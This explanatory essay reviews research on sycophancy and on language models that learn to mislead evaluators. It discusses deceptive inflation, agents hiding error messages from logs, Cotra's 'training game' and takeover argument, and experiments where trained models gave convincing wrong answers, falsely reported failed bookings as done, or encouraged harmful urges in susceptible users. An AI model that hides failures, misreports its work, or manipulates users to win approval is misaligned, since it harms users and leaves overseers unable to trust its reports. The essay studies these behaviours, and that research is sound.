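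When the selection was repeated using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the selected weights for Llama and 30% for Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. The overlap with weights selected for recalling facts was about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, so the two behaviors share many of their weights but not all. The model might use the shared weights to assess evidence, or just to favor answers endorsed in the prompt. They aren't needed for using context in general, since the altered models could still learn new labels from examples in the prompt.

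### Agreement is not praise

A model can also praise a user who gives a wrong answer, whether it agrees with the answer or corrects it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate representations of agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. They used simple arithmetic and factual statements for which the model knew the correct answer. For each behavior, they took the difference in average activations between examples with and without it, and used that difference as a direction for steering the model.

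In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise had low similarity to both at every layer. Steering toward false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where targeting praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

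The split between true and false agreement may only reflect the difference between true and false sentences, since an answer that repeats a false claim is itself false. It doesn't necessarily show that the model represents its answer as giving in to the user. The separation of praise is more convincing because the researchers varied praise and correctness independently. However, they wrote the praise themselves and had no realistic test of flattery.

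In the deletion experiment, removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on uncritical support in personal advice. Even the relationship between sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may vary by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found fairly unified representations of the two in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence about exam questions therefore can't be applied to flattery. Updating can't explain praise either, since calling someone brilliant doesn't revise an answer toward a claim.

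### Validation and assumptions about the user

The best evidence that sycophancy depends on a representation of the user comes from requests for personal advice. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind a message. Some of the messages were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because the writer was in the wrong. For these and similar messages, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation", while for trivia questions the descriptions were mostly about testing knowledge.

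To test whether a model's description of a user is related to how it answers, the researchers trained probes to predict the assumptions from the activations of two Llama models. They then used the probes' directions to steer the models' replies. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made the replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. The effects on factual questions were weaker and noisier, which again suggests that comforting someone and accepting a false answer are different processes.

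Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions might capture some other cause or only features of the wording. Contrary to their expectations, steering a model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more evasive. Still, steering assumptions reduced sycophancy about as much as steering directly against sycophancy did, and harmed answer quality less.

A model that assumes someone wants reassurance might give it to win approval, or because it thinks the person asked for it. The assumption may also be a poor guide to what people want from an AI. When people judged messages written to hint at a wish for validation, they said 94% of the time that someone sending the message to another person wanted comfort or reassurance. When they imagined sending the same message to an AI, the figure was 58%. A model could have learned the assumption from conversations between people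 and mistakenly applied it to its own users while sincerely trying to give them what they wanted.

Training can also change how a model's assumption about what a user wants affects its reply. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the motives of people who use AI. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users was more likely to assume that a user wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet it gave the least validating replies of any copy. In one case, it described the user as seeking "emotional leverage". Assuming that a user wants validation is evidently not enough to make a model provide it, though this training also made the model less aligned in other ways, which could partly explain why its replies were less validating.

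These results show that a representation of the user can affect validation, but not that the model predicts what the user will conclude from its reply, as a belief model does. A version of the audience test for personal advice could provide evidence of tailoring if the model excused a writer's bad behavior when the writer would read the reply, but judged it plainly when someone else would read it privately. Showing that a model deliberately manipulates particular users would require more evidence.

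### Why less deference can mean fewer corrections

A model that never changes its answer can't be sycophantic about facts, but it also can't learn from a user who is right. Shapira and colleagues added questions that frontier models had got wrong, with a user or a credible source suggesting the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the correct answer 21% of the time when a user suggested it and 27% when a credible source did. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

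Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it was also much less willing to accept well-supported corrections. The odds that Sonnet 5 adopted a suggestion were about 14 times higher when it came from a credible source than when it came from a user. For Opus 5, they were 1.4 times higher. These rates combine helpful and harmful changes, so neither a high nor a low rate is good in itself. Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its original answers.

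To reduce the influence of such differences, the researchers applied simple remedies for sycophancy to the same models. They used system prompts that warned against agreeing with the user and, for the open models, activation steering. Remedies that reduced deference to users also tended to reduce updating on credible sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

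Bayes' rule shows why this is costly. If a model is choosing between its own answer $A$ and a suggested answer $B$, a claim $c$ should change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(B\mid c)}{P(A\mid c)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(c\mid B)}{P(c\mid A)}.$$

Suppose there are four options, and the model assigns 85% probability to its own answer and 5% to each of the others. A source suggests $B$, one of the other options. The source is right 90% of the time and is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options when it errs. The last factor is $0.9/(0.1/3) = 27$, so the odds of $B$ against the model's answer rise from 0.06 to about 1.6. The model should switch, even if the source is wrong this time. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the factor is only 4.5, the odds reach about 0.26, and the model should keep its answer.

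Now suppose the model overrates the user and squares that factor to about 20. The odds rise to 1.2, so it wrongly switches. A remedy that halves the weight of every claim, by taking the square root of each factor, corrects this mistake. But it also shrinks the reliable source's factor from 27 to about 5.2, and the model now rejects a correction it should accept. A better remedy would reduce only the excess weight on the user. (Language models don't necessarily calculate this way, and Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging them.)

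To identify excessive agreement, we need a definition of sycophancy that doesn't count every change of mind. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives some cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less faithful to the evidence or less willing to correct the user. A model that accepts a sound correction meets only the first two. The researchers tried the definition on just 48 examples, and it doesn't specify how much a model should trust an ordinary user's confident claim.

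More selective interventions can reduce some of the damage. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared subtracting a fixed amount of the signal for the user's belief from a model's activations with subtracting an amount that depended on the signal's strength. The fixed subtraction reduced the models' general knowledge. The selective methods removed up to 90% of the shift caused by the user's belief and largely preserved scores in school mathematics, although MMLU scores still fell.

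But those methods aim to remove the influence of the user's belief, whether it is right or wrong. The tests of retained ability covered knowledge and reasoning, but none included a user correcting the model's mistake, so a model could pass them all and still ignore a user who was right.

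## When the score depends on what an evaluator believes

Sycophancy starts from something the user already believes. But a programmer reviewing an agent's work usually has no opinion of it until they look at a log or a summary. They use that to form a belief about what the agent did, and their score depends on that belief.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on human feedback does in this situation, which they call *partial observability*. The policy sees everything relevant in its environment, but the evaluator sees only part of it. For example, a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages that the model read. Longer tasks make this worse, because evaluators may not have time to read everything an agent did.

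### True return and believed return

Let $s$ be everything that happened in one run of a task, and $G(s)$ its *true return*, meaning how good the run really was by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only $O(s)$, such as a log. They consider the runs $s'$ that could have produced this log, give each a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and rate the run at the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

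This is the return the evaluator believes a run earned. $J(\pi)$ is the true return averaged over all of a policy's runs, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average believed return. Human comparisons carry information only about the believed return, so standard training raises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

An evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error of a run is $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. With a bar for the average over a policy's runs, Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy $\pi^*$, the one with the highest true return:

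- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. The evaluator overestimates the work more, and the policy looks better.
- *Overjustification*: $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. The evaluator underestimates the work less, but the work is worse.

Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates both with childhood chores in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch inflates the parents' opinion of the cleaning. A child overjustifies by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, which makes the cleaning take longer and keeps the parents from watching television in peace.

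The paper's main theorem is that a policy that is best by believed return, but not by true return, must show at least one of these failures, provided that $\pi^*$ isn't also best by believed return and that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator. The reason is short. Since $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$ for every run, the averages satisfy

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

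The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the left side is larger for it. This means that either $\bar E^+$ is higher or $\bar E^-$ is lower. A higher $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

The theorem describes the result of perfect training on unlimited comparisons, which no real training run reaches. It also assumes that people choose between believed returns as the standard formula for reward models predicts, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic. They leave out the case where an AI system tells the evaluator how things went, as a coding agent does in its closing message.

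### An agent that hides its errors

The paper's example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages away from the log. A simpler version shows how much depends on the evaluator. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. An open agent succeeds 80% of the time and leaves its errors in the log. A concealing agent suppresses all error messages and succeeds only 60% of the time, perhaps because it no longer reads them either.

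An evaluator who trusts the log assumes that a run with a clean log succeeded, so they rate the open agent 0.8 on average and the concealing agent 1.0. The open agent's overestimation error is zero, while the concealing agent's is 0.4, because 40% of its runs fail but are rated as successes. Both conditions for deceptive inflation hold, and training on these ratings favors the worse agent.

Now suppose the evaluator knows that this agent hides its errors. They can learn nothing from a clean log, so they rate every run 0.6. Each rating is still wrong, 0.4 too low when the run succeeded and 0.6 too high when it failed, but the rating errors cancel on average ($0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$). The open agent still scores 0.8, which is now the higher score. Lang and colleagues note that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ whenever an ideally rational evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the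 run, though they consider that unrealistic.

General suspicion is much less useful than knowing which agent hides errors. An evaluator may have heard that some agents do this but be unable to tell which agent wrote a given log. If they rate every clean log 0.6, the open agent's score falls too, since its successes also leave clean logs. It now averages $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, while the concealing agent averages 0.6. Lowering the rating further doesn't help, because the open agent always averages 80% of the rating for a clean log and the concealing agent gets all of it.

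Suspicion creates an opportunity for an agent that is as skilled as the open agent but prints a long log proving each success. Suppose reading this log reduces the evaluator's payoff by 0.05 per run.

| Agent | True return | Evaluator trusts clean logs | Evaluator distrusts all clean logs | Evaluator knows each agent's habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Concealing | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
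| Open, with long logs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The distrustful evaluator rewards the long logs. This is overjustification, because the logs reduce the underestimation error from 0.32 to zero but leave the true return 0.05 below the plain open agent's. With these numbers, concealment scores highest if the evaluator rates clean logs above 0.75, and otherwise the long logs do.

Lang and colleagues calculated such thresholds for their two examples and checked them in small simulations with an artificial evaluator. The switch between hiding errors and installing openly came exactly where they predicted. In the example with long logs, all but four of the simulated cases matched the predictions.

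Overjustification is sometimes acceptable. Filan points out that someone worried about an AI's actions might gladly give up some performance to stay well informed. The long logs reduced performance by 5 points out of 80, which many developers would probably accept.

### Deception by trial and error

Training can select the concealing agent even if that agent does not represent the evaluator's trust. Suppose a policy suppresses error messages in a small share $p$ of its attempts, at first by accident. With the trusting evaluator, those attempts score 1.0 on average and the others 0.8, so $p$ grows, just as agreement with users grows when it scores better than correction. The policy may learn only to add a few characters to a command, and it could keep adding them after the evaluator starts reading the raw error records.

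Emmons says in the interview that he and his coauthors deliberately chose a definition of deceptive inflation that doesn't depend on the agent's internal processes. It assumes that the agent learns by trial and error, and the agent need not model how people form beliefs. The term therefore describes a policy's effect on an evaluator, and the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is a plausible case. Finding deceptive inflation in a language model wouldn't show whether the cause was a trained habit, a model of the grader or a model of how people form beliefs.

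The choice has some odd consequences. A person with very poor judgment might conclude from an open refrigerator door that a robot had cleaned the whole house. Emmons answers that training would not select for opening the door unless this made the person approve. The reference policy causes another problem. If the best possible policy kept people extremely well informed, a policy that told them somewhat less could count as deceptive by comparison. The authors considered letting researchers choose their own reference policy, but thought it would be too easy to pick an unsuitable one by accident, since the choice can greatly change what the definition means in practice.

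### When a belief model earns extra reward

Predicting what an evaluator will believe helps a policy only when different evaluators would accept different answers. Suppose a policy can't solve a problem but can give either of two wrong answers. Half of the evaluators are programmers, who accept answer A and reject B, and half are accountants, who do the opposite. A policy that always gives A succeeds half the time, while one that identifies each evaluator's profession and chooses accordingly always succeeds. But if 98% of the evaluators are programmers, always giving A succeeds 98% of the time, and tailoring the answer adds only two percentage points.

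Real cues are also unreliable. Say that a person's writing style identifies their profession correctly 90% of the time. With equal numbers of programmers and accountants, following the cue raises the win rate from 50% to 90%. With 98% programmers, a person who writes like an accountant is really an accountant with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%,$$

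so the policy should give A anyway, and the cue is worth nothing.

The score also has to depend on who is judging. A reward model that pools everyone's ratings and has no information about the rater's profession will give A and B about the same score, whatever profession the policy guesses. Cues in the prompt describe the user, who may not be the rater. Tailoring should therefore raise the score most when people rate their own conversations, as they do with a thumbs-up button.

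Even tailoring doesn't require much of a belief model when there are only two kinds of evaluator, since a policy can learn from scores alone to give programmers answer A and accountants answer B. A belief model becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. If a reviewer may have opened any combination of ten files, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities, and a policy that stored a separate winning message for each would need a great deal of practice. A policy that tracks what the reviewer has read can instead follow the single rule of making no false claim that an opened file contradicts.

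Suppose the policy can also produce a correct answer, which both professions accept 70% of the time because it is sometimes hard to follow. Evaluators still accept tailored wrong answers more often while the policy can recognize who is evaluating it. If developers remove the cues that identify the evaluator, the best wrong answer is accepted only 50% of the time, so the correct answer becomes the better choice.

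### Cotra's argument that training favors modeling evaluators

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training a powerful enough model on human feedback would push it to model its evaluators and exploit their mistakes. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, with only basic safety measures. The essay ends with Alex seizing control, but the steps of the argument about evaluators come earlier and can be assessed separately.

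The argument begins with Alex's training, in which people reward work they judge to be good, on tasks ranging from mathematics to business advice, and use automatic scores where those seem adequate. Current training only partly fits this description, because unit tests and AI judges now assign many of the scores. A policy trained mostly on such scores has more to gain from modeling programs than from modeling people.

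Cotra then assumes that Alex becomes a creative planner that can handle unfamiliar situations, because the company needs this for research. Agents that read a scoring program and improvise a way around it already show some of this ability.

Alex would also understand the psychology of the people who score it. It could learn from their ratings what they look for, what they know and which biases they have, and the developers have good reasons to teach Alex how it was made. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affects essay grades. At the time, Cotra thought existing models lacked the necessary awareness of their situation. Models have since come much closer, judging by how o3 reasoned about its overseers, though it mostly reasoned about scoring in general rather than about what a particular person would wrongly conclude.

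The remaining premise is that people make *systematic* errors. A rater who presses the wrong button at random gives a model nothing to exploit, but if all raters share a mistaken belief, true answers that contradict it predictably score lower. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet about it. More ordinary errors include favoring quick fixes and neglecting rare disasters.

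Cotra concludes that Alex would get the most reward by "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible and knowingly ignoring what people intended whenever doing so would increase its reward. Honesty could at best match that reward, and only if Alex never encountered a situation in training where it could tell that deceiving someone would get it more.

The weakest step is the inference that training will produce whatever would score highest. Turner's argument about reward implies that an update strengthens what the policy actually did, so a strategy it never tries gets no reinforcement. Early attempts at manipulation would probably be clumsy, and raters who caught them would give them low scores, so training might steer the policy away from manipulation before it became good at it. A policy that already pursued reward could avoid this by waiting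 until it was skilled enough to succeed, but it would then have become a reward-seeker for some other reason.

Cotra isn't persuaded by objections of this kind. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model to pass up a strategy that earns more reward is claiming to know a specific way that training falls short. A good test of that knowledge would be to show that a model has an ability, reward it for using that ability, correctly predict that it will do something else instead, and repeat this across many different tasks.

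Another objection is that, even if all of Cotra's premises are true, a policy may gain little from modeling its judge's psychology. If the judge is easily satisfied, a fixed trick is enough. The policy that learned to answer "Solution" had nothing to gain from studying its judge, because the judge accepted that word almost every time. Human raters may be similar. If flattery works on nearly everyone, as Cotra suggests, a policy can use it on every rater.

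Cotra answers that training covers many different tasks and evaluators. The *Appendices* concede that in a narrow range of situations a model might lose little by following simple rules, but argue that the advantage of working out what scores well grows with the share of unfamiliar situations. Suppose simple rules score 0.9 in familiar situations and 0.3 in unfamiliar ones, while reasoning about the evaluator scores 0.9 and 0.7. If 5% of situations are unfamiliar, the reasoning adds 0.02 to the average score, and if half are, it adds 0.2. So the argument is much stronger for long, varied tasks with attentive judges than for the short comparisons that train a chatbot's tone.

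Variety among evaluators can therefore both help and hurt. Some researchers hope that if people with many different biases rate the answers, the biases will cancel out, leaving honesty. Cotra expects Alex to pick up cues about each evaluator's knowledge and politics instead, but agrees that it might behave less manipulatively when it couldn't tell who was judging. The example of the programmers and accountants supports both points, since tailoring answers there raises the score a lot with good cues and not at all without them.

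Developers could also use better-informed evaluators, with sixth graders judging how honest Alex is with third graders, ninth graders judging how honest it is with sixth graders, and so on. Cotra thinks that Alex would expect this progression to reach the best-informed people available and would always act as if they were judging. It would then be honest about everything those people could check, and it would not need to tailor its answers because it would have only one kind of evaluator to model.

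### A reporter that answers as a person would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training an AI to answer questions about what happened might not remedy partial observability. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, a second network predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and people rate the predicted video. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

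The predictor must contain information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterward. So the developers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't follow.

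Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and list of actions, and reports that. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

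If the people who label the simple cases never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score, so the score can't determine which one training will find. Mistakes can give the human simulator a higher score. Suppose there are 10,000 labeled cases, and in 50 of them a misleading reflection fools everybody. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator loses points on those 50 because its correct answers don't match the labels. The mistakes have to be predictable, because neither reporter can match a random slip.

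A human simulator has a belief model in the sense used here, because it represents what a person has seen and would conclude, and bases its answer on that. Unlike an agent that hides errors to look successful, it doesn't choose its answer for the effect on anyone. It also goes further than a sycophantic chatbot that repeats a user's stated opinion, because it has to infer a belief that nobody has expressed.

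Christiano and colleagues propose a way of training and then look for any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their argument shows that good answers on checkable questions are weak evidence of honesty on questions people can't check, but they don't claim that real training would produce a human simulator. Simulating a person's whole chain of reasoning might well be harder to learn than reading off where the diamond is.

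The obvious fixes also have counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The proposal relies on a direct translator giving different answers for two situations that look identical on camera, while a human simulator gives the same answer for both. But a reporter could earn that reward by adding random variation.

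### Learning from feedback while allowing for false beliefs

Instead of questioning the AI, developers could credit each approval to what the evaluator believed had happened, as proposed for the robot hand. Lang and colleagues studied to what extent this could work if developers knew the evaluator's beliefs $B(s' \mid o)$ exactly.

An evaluator's ratings can identify their values only up to what is called the *ambiguity*. Ratings reveal the average value of the runs that the evaluator considers possible, so two sets of values with the same averages lead to identical feedback. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely and rates it 5. The run without suppression and the run with it could be worth 5 and 5, 1 and 9, or −90 and 100, respectively. The feedback fits all three pairs, but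 training on either of the last two would teach the agent to suppress error messages.

Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of their examples. Standard training never found the truly best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback left the values ambiguous, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When there is ambiguity, accounting for beliefs can sometimes do worse than standard training.

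No one can write down a person's beliefs about every possible run of a coding agent. Lang and Forré therefore describe an evaluator by the *features* of a run that the evaluator cares about and what the evaluator believes about each. The true value of a run is a weighted sum of its actual features, and the evaluator's rating is the same weighted sum applied to the features the evaluator believes the run has.

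Suppose a reviewer cares whether code works and whether it has a security hole, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. They miss the hole in one program and rate it 1. They notice the hole in another and rate it −4. If the developers know what the reviewer noticed, they get

$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = -4,$$

so $w_2 = -5$, and the program that got a 1 was really worth −4. The reviewer's feedback has exposed a mistake that the reviewer never noticed.

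The calculation assumes that values are a weighted sum of features and that the feedback is varied enough to determine each weight. If the reviewer never notices a security hole, the feedback can't determine $w_2$. The calculation also assumes that the developers are right about what the reviewer noticed. Suppose they already know from a program without holes that $w_1 = 1$. If they wrongly assume that the reviewer saw the hole in the program rated 1, they will conclude that $w_2 = 0$ and that security holes do no harm.

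Lang and Forré relax the need for an exact list of features. A larger set is enough if it can express everything the evaluator cares about and believes. They propose taking such a set from the internal representations of a large pretrained model given only what the evaluator sees. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't establish whether these representations match a real person's mistakes closely enough. The belief model is part of the process that interprets the feedback, not part of the policy. But a policy built from the same pretrained model would presumably have much of the same knowledge about people and could use it to mislead them.

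Another approach is to automate inspection of the whole run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that earlier methods for modeling evaluators' beliefs are impractical for open-ended tasks because they need a handwritten list of possible beliefs. They train a monitor that reads everything the agent did and points out deception, while a separate verifier checks the monitor's claims. The agent receives a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for each confirmed claim.

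If a confirmed claim is worth 1 and occurs in the 40% of runs where the agent that hides its errors conceals a failure, that agent's score with the trusting evaluator would fall to $1.0 - 0.4\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, this is lower than the open agent's 0.8, so hiding errors no longer earns the higher score. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative, and it still helped when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. The method requires a verifier whose errors are small enough that correct accusations still outscore false ones. The verifier in the experiments relied on a language model, so an agent might learn to exploit its errors, as policies have exploited other AI judges.

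## Experiments in which models mislead human evaluators

Deceptive inflation occurs when evaluators overrate a policy's work and the policy scores better as a result. It is a prediction about ideal training. Two experiments from 2024 tested for something similar in language models, one with paid human evaluators and the other with simulated users.

### Timed evaluators and two small models

Wen and colleagues trained one model for reading comprehension and another for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters, and asked people to judge the models' output before and after reinforcement learning.

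In the reading task, the model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picks one and argues for it. The researchers trained it separately on two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated earlier human judgments of such arguments and a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

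Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of a model they were judging.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
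|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setup. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. The evaluators in the first row had two answers to choose from and ended up doing worse than chance.

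The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers in each setup and for nine of the ten programmers, though with so few programmers, that last result is only just statistically significant.

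Before training, the reading model also invented evidence, but the evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more believable, and its arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. In one case, it made up figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

### People misled by a reward that ran two tests

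The programming result is the most informative about the mechanism, because no person judged anything during that training. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large numbers and complicated strings. The researchers then rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the untrained model's attempts passed most often.

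The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). The correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although training had never included those tests. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests, although it passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

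Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles small inputs will pass the two simplest tests and most other simple tests, whoever writes them. The researchers had studied the evaluators and built what they learned into the reward, so the policy could mislead them without representing them.

The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the program passed. The grader only ran the programs, so training can't have selected the tangled code for its effect on people, even though it looks like deliberate concealment. Training may have favored it for some other reason, such as fitting a length limit.

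It is more plausible that the policy modeled evaluators' beliefs in the reading task, because both reward models learned from human judgments and so could reward whatever persuades people. But the policy could also have learned to write persuasively without modeling beliefs. It had no information about the particular person who would read its answer, so at most it could have represented a typical evaluator.

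When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from their model's activations. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%, at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write vulnerable programs when a trigger appears. On their model, even an improved version of the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model had learned to pass easy tests without representing its programs as wrong, let alone deceptive. But the probe was built from questions about whether the model was a helpful AI, so it could also have missed a different kind of representation.

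### What the critics found in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that an unrealistic setup produced much of this effect, which Wen and colleagues had presented as an unintended result of standard training. The critics read the code and found that the reading policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

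The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right, whether or not its answer was true. When the critics reran the original setup, their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the full stories to both the policy and the general reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original pattern must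 also have depended on the model or the prompts.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. This is a reasonable defense of a grader that hasn't read the story, but it is weak when applied to the policy, since a developer would normally make sure that a model can see the text it has to answer questions about. The 2024 paper also doesn't mention either restriction.

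Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so their critique doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such models. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Missing instructions would make programs wrong more often, but they don't obviously explain why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, so the programming result seems more reliable than the reading ones.

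The critique makes it even less likely that the policy models its evaluators' beliefs in the reading task. The policy has usually seen about a tenth of the story, so it doesn't know the right answer and can't be hiding it. It can guess an answer and write the kind of argument that scored well before.

### A policy that singles out susceptible users

Carroll had also co-led an experiment on feedback from users. A model often has information about its users that it lacks about hired evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the policy, and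 repeated the process.

In one environment, a user asks the model to book a flight, a hotel or a restaurant table. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the plan, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

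The false claim leaves the user with a false belief, but the policy can make the claim without modeling what the user believes. The tool failed every time and no user ever saw the failure, so the rule "after an error, report success" is enough to produce this behavior. Letting some users see the tool's output would test this, because a policy that tracked what users had seen would stop lying to those users.

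In another environment, which resembles therapy, users describe an urge to gamble, drink, steal or hurt someone. Users the researchers call "gameable" reward the model for encouraging the urge, while the others reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else sound advice. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored the same as it had before training.

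The model clearly treated users differently, but it may have been responding to a cue in the text. Each message came with a short profile, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore replaced or removed this description in follow-up experiments where half of the users were gameable.

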